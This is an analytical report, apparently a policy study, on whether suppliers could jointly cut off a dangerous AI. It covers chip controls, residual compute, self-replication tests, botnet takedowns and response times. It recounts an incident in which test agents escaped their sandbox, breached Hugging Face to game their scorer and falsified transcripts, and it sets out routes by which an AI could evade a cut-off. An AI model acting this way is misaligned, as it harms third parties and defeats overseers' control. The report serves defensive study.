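The sales grew slowly, and many requests were not approved. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* notes that in May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. China's government had held back purchases. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s in China in the three months to October, then stopped shipping them. At the agreed 25%, the American government's share of those sales would be $600 million.

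Martin argues that a leading country persuades others to join sanctions by bearing a cost itself. The United States, however, was taking a share of the revenue from chip sales while asking countries like Malaysia to forgo their own sales. If Washington asked a cloud firm to drop a suspect AI, the firm would have to consider that a competitor might get permission to serve the AI a few months later.

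### Slowing a rival and stopping a program

An embargo can sharply limit what a country buys even when many goods get through. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025. Companies then asked to ship twelve times as many in six months, although some probably asked for more than they expected to get. The controls therefore seem to have kept China well short of what it wanted to buy. For cutting off an AI, however, the number of smuggled chips matters more than the shortage. If they amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents, they could run 220,000 copies of the illustrative model, and seizing 99% of them would still leave enough to run 2,200.

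New smuggling routes take time to set up, which partly helps the coalition. Smugglers needed more than a year to build a large trade in AI chips, and Russia's chip imports fell sharply for several months in 2022 before new middlemen replaced the old suppliers. A cut-off of only a few weeks might be over before anyone could organize a new route. The coalition would still have to deal with resellers already in business, and the cut-off would have to last much longer if somebody kept a copy of the weights.

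Server time also differs from most embargoed goods because nobody can store it. A smuggled chip works for years after the smuggler goes to prison, and the Soviet Union kept its milling machines. But an AI that rents from a defecting cloud firm loses those servers as soon as the firm gives in to the coalition. The coalition can therefore reverse a leak of rented computing power, unless the AI has used the time to copy itself elsewhere.

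Governments may also find it easier to agree on stopping one identified program than on punishing a country. Sanctions hurt the target's whole economy and often the coalition's own exporters, while closing one AI's accounts would cost most countries almost nothing. Hufbauer says countries were unusually united against Iraq in 1990 because nearly all of them faced a threat to their security and to the world's oil. An AI that had attacked hospitals in several countries might produce similar unity. He also finds that sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes when prior relations had been cordial, but in only 18% when they had been hostile. If this applies to cut-offs, the United States would have a better chance of persuading Japan to close an AI's accounts than of persuading China, where officials would remember the chip controls.

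Such agreement helps only if the coalition can tell where the program is running. Sanctions lists name companies and people, and the Janford case suggests that a buyer can easily get a new name. An AI's operator could just as easily open an account under a new name. Smuggled hardware is harder still to find. Barnett points out that it may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that governments would use to track chips, so the AI might still have somewhere to run even if every known supplier refused.

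## Computing power outside the suppliers' control

If every member of the coalition refused to serve a suspect AI, it could still run on machines they don't control. The computing power left within its reach is called residual compute. It includes private servers, chips for rent on small marketplaces, data centers in countries outside the coalition, graphics cards in home computers, and devices used without their owners' knowledge.

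### What the large suppliers don't hold

According to Epoch AI's ownership figures, about 24% of the world's AI computing power, or 4.8 million H100-equivalents, belonged to neither the five big American owners nor Chinese companies at the end of 2025. That share includes large cloud firms such as CoreWeave as well as small rental firms and universities, so it doesn't show how much the small owners have. Chinese companies had about 1 million H100-equivalents, and smugglers may have brought in another 660,000.

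If the owners of three-quarters of the 4.8 million chips join the refusal and China does not, that leaves 1.2 million chips outside China and about 1.7 million inside it, or 2.9 million in total. Some smuggled chips may be counted twice, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty about how many of these chips an AI could use. Most are busy with other work, and many belong to owners who would never rent to a stranger.

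The amount of computing power outside the suppliers' control will probably grow. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is rising rapidly, although most AI chips are still in American data centers. He suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would leave the chips with owners who can close a customer's account.

### How many copies could run

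The number of copies is the reachable computing power divided by the hardware one copy needs. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. A copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, so the table assumes 16 chips per copy, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. It also uses the earlier rental price of $3 an hour per chip and a 30-day month.

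| Share of the 2.9 million the AI can reach | Chips | Copies | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,900 | 180 | $6 million |
| 1% | 29,000 | 1,800 | $63 million |
| 10% | 290,000 | 18,000 | $630 million |

For comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet of chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 106,000 copies of this model. Because the chips process requests in batches, each of the 1,800 copies could work on dozens of tasks at once. Compressing the weights to half their size would roughly double the number of copies, though it would usually reduce quality somewhat.

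The range is wide because the share of computing power the AI could reach is a guess. The number of copies would fall by more than half if China joined and also shut down the smuggled chips. The number would fall by nine-tenths if small hosting firms checked their customers well enough to cut the AI's share from 1% to 0.1%. Better checks by small firms might therefore reduce the number of copies more than adding another large member, and they would be easier to get than China's consent.

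The last column may matter most. One copy costs about $35,000 a month to host, so an AI with $1 million a month could afford only 29 copies, however many chips were available. Freezing its money would reduce the number of copies even if nobody found the servers. This limit doesn't apply if the AI pays no rent because a government or sympathetic owner hosts it or somebody has hijacked the machines.

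### Home computers and hijacked devices

The best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model in the table would need at least 32 cards. If the cards were in 32 homes, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. At 30 milliseconds per step, the copy would produce about one token a second, compared with perhaps 50 in a data center. It could work on many tasks at once, but a task that takes a day in a data center would take about seven weeks.

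Two existing networks suggest how much computing power scattered owners might supply. Folding@home simulates proteins for medical research on volunteers' computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the network's peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which equals 1,200 to 36,000 H100s, depending on the precision required. Bitcoin's network is much larger because its members earn money. Epoch values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center of roughly a gigawatt, or about 700,000 H100s. Bitcoin machines can't run AI models, so this figure only shows how much hardware people will buy and run when they can earn money from it. A suspect AI would probably attract fewer volunteers than medical research did, and would have to compete with ordinary customers for paid machines.

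Smaller models need far less computing power. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The model ran, but slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At 15 boxes per copy, an assumed million hijacked boxes could run about 67,000 copies. Such a small model is much less capable than the AI that a coalition would probably want to stop. But the coalition couldn't stop these copies by closing an account, and the boxes' owners wouldn't know that anything was running on them.

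### When the weights are already public

An AI can use computers outside the suppliers' control only if a copy of its weights is available there. If only the developer and its cloud firms hold the weights, the coalition may be able to keep them from spreading. If the developer has published them, people may have saved them on thousands of disks, any of which can be used to start a new copy. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread when a developer has shared a model with a limited group, though they could hardly verify that nobody had passed it on.

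Published weights also weaken other defenses. The British government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and turn off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. The suspect AI might therefore be a version that a stranger altered without the original developer's knowledge.

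*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* expresses the hope that an emergency regime could leave consumer computers alone, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread. It gives monitoring or restricting consumer hardware a low readiness grade. A coalition dealing with a published model would therefore have to act on machines it has no good way to monitor.

### Training a successor

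A cut-off that leaves some copies running could still stop the AI from training a more powerful successor. Training needs far more chips than running a copy does, and those chips must exchange far more data because they are all adjusting the same set of weights.

Large companies can already spread training over several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide a 10-gigawatt training run among a dozen large sites thousands of kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from training by a community over the internet. Only community training is relevant here, since the large sites would belong to suppliers that had refused to serve the AI.

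Epoch calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years if the machines compared results after every step, because each of the 235,000 comparisons would take about eight days. Machines can compare less often. In one method, each works through up to 500 steps alone before they combine their results, with only a small loss in quality. The loss grows with the number of machines, though. Epoch extrapolates that a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

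The largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network that Epoch found, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a model with 72 billion weights at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, the illustrative training run in the first section would take 11 weeks, and one on the scale of Grok 4 about twenty years.

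But these projects have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs. If both rates continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen this decade, because the networks would have trouble collecting enough chips, but it expects that they could still grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Barnett cites several later papers from 2026 on efficient distributed training, by both leading AI companies and smaller groups.

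The AI in the 1% row of the table would have trouble training a successor. Even if all 29,000 of its chips were in one building and none were running copies of it, a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about 20 months. That estimate will go out of date quickly. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A year later, at the low end of that range, the same result would take about 7 months.

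An AI could also improve without training a new model from scratch. In one kind of further training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The attempts can run on separate machines that rarely communicate. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. A cut-off that prevents a successor may therefore still let the current model improve at particular tasks.

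### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

All these estimates assume that somebody or something puts the copies on the machines. A human sympathizer could do it. For an AI to do it alone, it would have to try and then succeed, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats as separate questions.

UK AISI's RepliBench tests AI models on tasks such as buying server time and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them, which a cut-off would force an AI to do repeatedly.

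UK AISI says models are unlikely to succeed at copying themselves in the real world for now, because they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Its test tasks are simplified, and many of the outside services are simulated. The institute says the results are more informative when a model fails, because a model that can't do the individual tasks probably can't copy itself, while one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting this spontaneously.

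Other studies of 2025 models are no more conclusive. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) tested whether copies could keep going in new settings and found significant obstacles, including models losing track of what they had been doing. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflict. They stress that the rating applies to the evidence and that the models studied are a generation old.

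In 2026, Anthropic tested the whole process by setting up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placing a self-copying program on one of them. The researchers had removed some security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Anthropic expects small models to match it by the end of 2026.

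Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would spread by itself or could get into a protected device. But it shows that one freely available model could do the installation work once it had access. AISI's models had been weakest at that work a year earlier.

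Concern about this ability predates the tests. In 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards in its safety policy. It downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's list of triggers in February 2026. Eight months later, the company warned that small models might soon be able to replicate autonomously.

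### A few thousand slow copies

One reading of this evidence is that computing power outside the suppliers' control makes any cut-off incomplete. Even the lowest row of the table leaves 180 copies, and the AI could restart from a single stored file. That might be enough for an AI that needed only to wait, or to do a few harmful things well. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop an AI that has spread widely, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear pulses or shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail.

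The remaining copies might instead be too slow, scattered and exposed to do much. A copy on 16 chips draws about 22 kilowatts, as much as 18 American homes, so its host would probably notice the electricity bill. Moving a terabyte out over a typical home connection takes about 37 hours. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts told Live Science that transferring even hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. But a data center can send a terabyte in minutes, and nobody monitors most household devices.

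The second reading seems more plausible for a large model that must rent its servers, and the first for a small model that has spread to devices nobody watches. To narrow the uncertainty, a coalition could make test purchases to find out how many small hosting firms check who is paying, and measure how well a terabyte-sized model works when split across computers in ordinary homes. It could also add defenders who try to find the copies to replication tests, although Uuk and colleagues warn that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly.

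It would also help to know how much a copy can earn. If it earns less than the $35,000 a month it costs to host, the number of rented copies will shrink as the AI's money runs out. If it earns more, the AI can pay for more copies until no other hosts will rent to it.

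## What botnet takedowns show about joint action by many firms

Criminals run botnets on millions of hijacked computers, which they use to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic. Companies and police have spent nearly twenty years learning to work together to stop them. Cutting off a botnet takes domain registries, hosting firms, software makers, police and courts in many countries, none of which can command all the others. These operations, called takedowns, are therefore the closest working precedent for a joint refusal.

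### From mapping to cleanup

An infected computer regularly contacts a command server for instructions, usually by looking up a domain name. A takedown tries to break that link. Researchers start by infecting a computer of their own, watching what it contacts, and taking the malicious program apart to find its backup addresses. In one case, a single researcher's report led police to 200 servers in the Netherlands that controlled at least 17 million devices, according to the Dutch cybersecurity agency, NCSC (2026). Mapping a botnet takes much longer when infected machines pass instructions directly to each other. Europol, the EU's police agency, began working on one such botnet, Sality, in 2017, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*. An American-led operation disrupted it in August 2026.

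The defenders then need legal authority. Police can obtain warrants. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) describes how US investigators used them in March 2026 to seize American domain names and virtual servers belonging to four botnets. Companies can also sue. In February 2010, Microsoft sued the unknown operators of the Waledac botnet as "John Does", and a federal court in Virginia ordered the registry Verisign to suspend 277 domain names. The court kept the order secret until it took effect, because a warning would have let the operators move. Microsoft has often used civil orders since, but an American court can't compel a registry or hosting firm that operates only abroad.

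The seizures have to happen at nearly the same time, since an operator with one working server can use it to send the whole botnet new addresses. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company whose customers controlled several of the largest spam botnets. Four days later, McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used those hours to move it to new servers. The partners in the Sality operation held weekly calls in its final weeks to avoid such gaps.

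Defenders usually redirect the infected machines to their own server, called a sinkhole, which gives no harmful instructions and records which machines are infected. The last step is to remove the malicious program from those machines. Police can sometimes send a command that deletes it. Otherwise they notify the owners, directly or through internet providers, and rely on them to remove it.

### Conficker's daily list of names

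Conficker, a program that began spreading by itself in November 2008, infected at least five million Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought Conficker, describes in detail how they cooperated.

Every day, each computer infected with Conficker generated the same list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The defenders had to block every name, because Conficker's author needed to register only one. Researchers soon worked out how to predict the list, which let defenders register the names first, but they had to pay for them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how one small firm, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day, at first with its own money. Not long before, the security company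 FireEye had used the same method against the Srizbi botnet. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford to continue.

Registries could block the names much more cheaply. Each domain ending, such as .com or .cn, has a registry that keeps its list of names. Conficker's first version used five endings, and three companies, Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all of them. Neustar asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the world's domain names, to waive its registration fees. Nobody had asked for this before, but ICANN agreed.

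In early February 2009, staff from ICANN, the three registries, Microsoft and the FBI met at a conference in Atlanta that ICANN had arranged for other reasons. They became the core of the Conficker Working Group, which eventually listed 30 organizations as members, including rival antivirus companies. When the group announced itself on February 12, it had already registered every domain name for the next ten days.

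China's help was easier to get than the group expected. The second version of Conficker added domain names ending in .cn, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block them soon after a national holiday. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that China even took over names already in use without checking who owned them.

Conficker's author responded four days after the announcement with a new version that could receive updates without using domain names. Another version, found within weeks, was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over more than 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to countries. The defenders knew the start date because it was in the code.

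ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries would not act without a court order, and Piscitello notes that even a one-day delay could hamper the response because the list of names to block changed daily. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated, and the Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked every name on April 1.

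Defenders could miss a few of the new version's names without much harm, but they needed every country to take part. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so an author who registered a single missed name would have reached about 1% of the computers that day. If the names were spread evenly over 116 endings, each registry was responsible for about 430, and a computer had a 99% chance of trying at least one of those. An author who could register all the names under one uncooperative country's ending could therefore have reached almost every computer running that version within a day.

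### The limits of a volunteer group

Voluntary membership made it easier for competitors to join, because nobody could overrule them, but it also limited what the group could ask of its members. One member called it a "coalition of the willing" and said "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Many members had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends, so it was hard to hold anyone responsible for checking the daily lists. In March, human error left a few domain names unregistered, and some infected computers switched to the newer version. Nearly a million computers switched in total.

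The blocking also did not stop the author from using those computers. On April 8, the computers began passing each other an update that installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software. Most members still considered the group a success, because it had kept the author from updating the millions of other infected computers or launching a major attack. The author may also have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity.

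Most country registries agreed to keep blocking names only until the end of 2009. Some then stopped blocking names for the newer version, because it took staff time or because they were unsure of their legal position at home. The group's mailing list had grown to at least 300 people by late March, and members worried that Conficker's author was reading it. Conficker also took experts away from other threats. One member thought the Zeus botnet had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

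The group never caught the author, although police in several countries arrested people linked to the fake antivirus scheme in 2011. It also failed to clean most of the infected computers. Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to count infections in 62 countries, and found that nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. National centers that helped people clean their computers had no visible effect on how fast infections disappeared. Infections even seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have thought that a botnet nobody controlled wasn't worth cleaning up. In *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, Bekker (2019) still put the number of exposed computers at up to 500,000.

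### How long botnets stayed down

Later takedowns had more help from police and courts, but most of the botnets they targeted came back. In the table, recovery means a botnet's first clear return to activity, which may be well below its earlier level.

| Operation | Parties | Preparation | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Two carriers, alerted by a journalist | About four months of research | Spam worldwide fell by at least half on most estimates | Srizbi in about two weeks, total spam in about four months |
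| TrickBot, October 2020 | Microsoft, telecom and security firms, a US court | Months | 120 of 128 servers disabled, by Microsoft's count | Weeks |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Police in eight countries | About two years | Police took over the botnet and later deleted the program | Ten months |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | Police in seven countries | Unclear | FBI found 700,000 infected computers and sent an uninstaller | Under four months, on a small scale |
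| Operation Endgame, May 2024 | Police in seven countries | More than 50 coordination calls | Over 100 servers and 2,000 domains, four arrests | Successor groups within a year |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Microsoft, US, European and Japanese authorities | At least two months | About 2,300 domains | Weeks |
| Operation Endgame, November 2026 | Police in nine countries, over 30 partners | Five months after the previous round | 235 servers and 257 domains | Too early to tell |

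Operation Endgame is a continuing European and North American campaign against programs that give criminals access to other people's computers. The 2024 results come from the EU agency Eurojust, as reported by Fortune (2024), and the November 2026 figures from Europol, as reported in Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026).

Reports that a botnet has returned often come from security companies, which have an interest in selling protection. But several returns are confirmed, because police had to act again. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Qakbot and TrickBot were among the targets of another round of Endgame in May 2025. German investigators also acknowledged that the operators of StealC, a password-stealing program, had rebuilt their servers after a takedown in June 2026. Police acted again in November, less than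 five months later (Presse Augsburg, *Operation Endgame*).

### Arrests, central servers and repeated action

Arrests don't reliably keep a botnet down. Ukrainian police arrested two people in the operation against Emotet, but the botnet returned, perhaps because others knew how to rebuild it. Rustock, which had survived the McColo shutdown in 2008, never recovered from a second takedown in March 2011, even though police arrested nobody at the time. Microsoft obtained a court order through a civil lawsuit and, with US marshals, seized Rustock's command servers in seven American cities. Chinese authorities helped Microsoft block the botnet's backup domain names.

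When malware relies on a few central command servers, taking them down can have a large immediate effect, as with the 200 servers in the Netherlands, but the effect may not last. StealC's operators rented the program to other criminals and could keep doing so once they had new servers. Rustock's operators lost contact with the infected computers, which were harder to replace than servers.

Repeated action seems the most promising way to deal with operators who rebuild. StealC had moved much of its new infrastructure to a hosting firm that ignores complaints about its customers. German and Dutch police shut down that firm in late October. In November they took down 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Since 2024, Endgame has also led to 47 arrest warrants, and authorities have seized or frozen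 more than €270 million. This probably makes the business riskier and more expensive, but it is hard to tell by how much, because police announce how many servers they seized, which is a better measure of their effort than of the crime they prevented.

The number of parties didn't predict success in these cases. Two carriers cut the world's spam by half or more in a day, at least for a while, because so many botnets depended on one hosting company. This fits the earlier argument for organizing a refusal around choke points. Conficker's author seems to have understood this too, and spread the worm's domain names across so many countries that no small group of registries could block them all.

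### Criminals, cheap domain names and copied weights

Botnet operators rarely defend themselves in public. Nobody went to court to defend Waledac's domain names, so the judge heard only Microsoft's side. A suspect AI's developer would send lawyers, and its customers might support them. Even against criminals, the coalitions are incomplete, and neither Russia nor China is among the nine countries in the November 2026 operation. One of the programs police targeted that June has links to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks*.

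Refusing to serve a botnet also costs little. A domain name costs around $10 a year, and Conficker's author had not registered most of the names that the registries blocked. Some registries still found the work too expensive to continue. Amazon would lose about $200 million a week by refusing to serve Anthropic, so the registries' cooperation is weak evidence of what Amazon would do. It is better evidence for a small case, such as closing an account that rents a few thousand chips. Mistakes also did little harm. The Conficker group wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites and restored them promptly, whereas a wrongly suspended AI company could lose customers permanently.

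The defenders also had time to respond. Conficker's author took days or weeks to release each new version, and the registries had several weeks' notice of the largest change. An AI might adapt much faster, and could act against the takedown without waiting for an operator's instructions.

A large AI on rented servers would be easier to stop than a botnet in one respect, because each server's owner can find it and switch it off. The biggest owners of AI chips also have some practice working together against botnets. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Oracle among the firms that assisted the March 2026 investigation. Microsoft took part in the June round of Endgame, and Facebook, now Meta, belonged to the Conficker group. If Weber's experiments on growing groups are a guide, this history could make a larger refusal easier to organize.

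Botnet takedowns are less encouraging about AI copies on hijacked devices. An ordinary infected computer does little harm once it loses contact with its operator. A copy of an AI has its own weights and could keep working without instructions, so defenders would have to clean each machine, the step that failed with Conficker. Kimwolf, one of the four botnets in the March operation, had hijacked more than two million Android devices, mostly cheap smart TVs and TV boxes, so the previous section's assumption of a million hijacked boxes is realistic.

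## How long joint action takes and how fast an AI can move

Police spent about two years preparing the Emotet takedown. A suspect AI might have moved elsewhere by then. Before suppliers can refuse it service, somebody has to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular AI on particular accounts, and get the suppliers to decide. The suppliers then have to execute the decision. If these four steps take D, A, C and E, and the AI needs time X to reach supplies outside the coalition, the cut-off works only if

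D + A + C + E < X

where both sides start at the moment the AI begins looking for those supplies. The best evidence about the left side comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a software weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. The models work as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. But they could download software from a shared internal store called Artifactory.

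In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and on May 26 some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. On June 26, agents gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that the test did not have to stop.

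On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. Responders discovered the break-in the next day and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

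### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet again. That evening, agents set up a new message board in Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

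On July 9, agents exploited an application that a customer of the cloud firm Modal had left open to the public, and ran their own code there. On July 10, they found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public dataset. Early on July 11, they uploaded a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal some of its passwords, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on such a server. In less than 13 hours, they went from that one server to administrator-level access in several groups of servers. By July 13, they had downloaded some of the company's private source code.

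Hugging Face detected the attack with an AI system that sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so it was probably on Monday, July 13, after the agents had spent the weekend inside the company's systems. On July 13 the company locked the agents out and contacted Modal, which they were using as a base. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the last at 14:14 that day.

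The attack had already slowed by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They think something outside the agents' control ended those runs, but they don't say what. Hugging Face therefore locked out a weaker attacker than it would have faced a day earlier.

The July 16 disclosure said that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and did not know which AI model was behind it.

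### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility the next day.

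Hugging Face therefore locked out the agents a week before their owner was identified. It could do this because it controlled the servers they had entered. A cloud firm could similarly suspend an account that was attacking other customers and investigate afterward. But the lockout protected only Hugging Face. The tests continued at OpenAI for another six days, and on July 19 agents running a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of Artifactory.

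A joint refusal usually needs attribution, since the other suppliers have to know whose accounts to close. In this case each company held part of the evidence, and neither recognized the connection until they compared passwords. If they had exchanged technical details on July 17, they might have done so three days sooner.

Shutting the model down was slow too, even though OpenAI owned it and needed nobody's consent. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A coalition of cloud firms would have to find copies in many customers' accounts without the developer's records, and perhaps against the developer's wishes.

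### Proving what the AI was trying to do

Investigators may know which AI carried out an attack without knowing whether it is acting against human control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an agent's behavior could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The METR and Redwood investigators agreed on their assignment with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26. They spent six days at OpenAI, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and about $400,000 in free computing. An investigation could take much longer if the developer were reluctant to cooperate.

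AI can speed up an investigation, but it may refuse to help or give unreliable results. Commercial models refused to analyze Hugging Face's attack logs because the logs looked like hacking requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own servers, and its AI agents then analyzed the logs in hours instead of days. The METR and Redwood team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

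A supplier that waits for a finished investigation before refusing service would therefore add weeks to A. It could act much sooner on narrower evidence, such as proof that an account was used to break into a hospital's computers.

### From automatic relays to the Security Council

Electricity grids can respond to an emergency with almost no time spent on decisions. When a sudden loss of generation lowers a grid's frequency, automatic relays disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout. On August 9, 2019, relays in Britain cut off about a million customers just over a minute after a lightning strike. Engineers had chosen the frequency limit in advance, so nobody had to identify a culprit or call a meeting. Operators restored the supply within an hour, but trains remained disrupted for much longer.

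A new OpenAI rule gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm before they must pause the activity. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag from its AI monitor, at any hour for the most severe alerts, so a pause should come within about an hour of the flag. The rule also changes how staff must handle real alarms that look harmless. On June 27, staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. The new rule would probably have required them to pause the test.

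The rule doesn't shorten the time before an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this. Axios reports that in ten trials, Anthropic's monitoring never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks and caught only 8 every time.

Governments can also act quickly when the evidence is obvious. Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the UN Security Council imposed a nearly complete trade embargo on August 6. Detecting the invasion and attributing it to Iraq took no time, since Iraq's army was in Kuwait City. Enforcement took longer because the Council did not authorize navies to stop ships until August 25.

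| Response | What started the clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| British grid relays disconnect customers, 2019 | Lightning strike | Just over a minute |
| OpenAI's staff pause an agent | Page to staff | 30 minutes at most |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | 90 minutes allowed |
| OpenAI begins stopping its tests, July 2026 | Security alert | 5.5 hours |
| UN embargo on Iraq, 1990 | Invasion | 4 days |
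| OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | Hugging Face's lockout | 7 days |
| Police take down Emotet, 2021 | Start of preparation | About two years |

Responses are fastest when someone has decided beforehand who will act and on what signal. Even then, people may hesitate. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although anyone could have stopped it with the marked button beside it. Executives deciding whether to cut off a large customer would have less obvious evidence and more to lose.

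### Waiting for the last supplier

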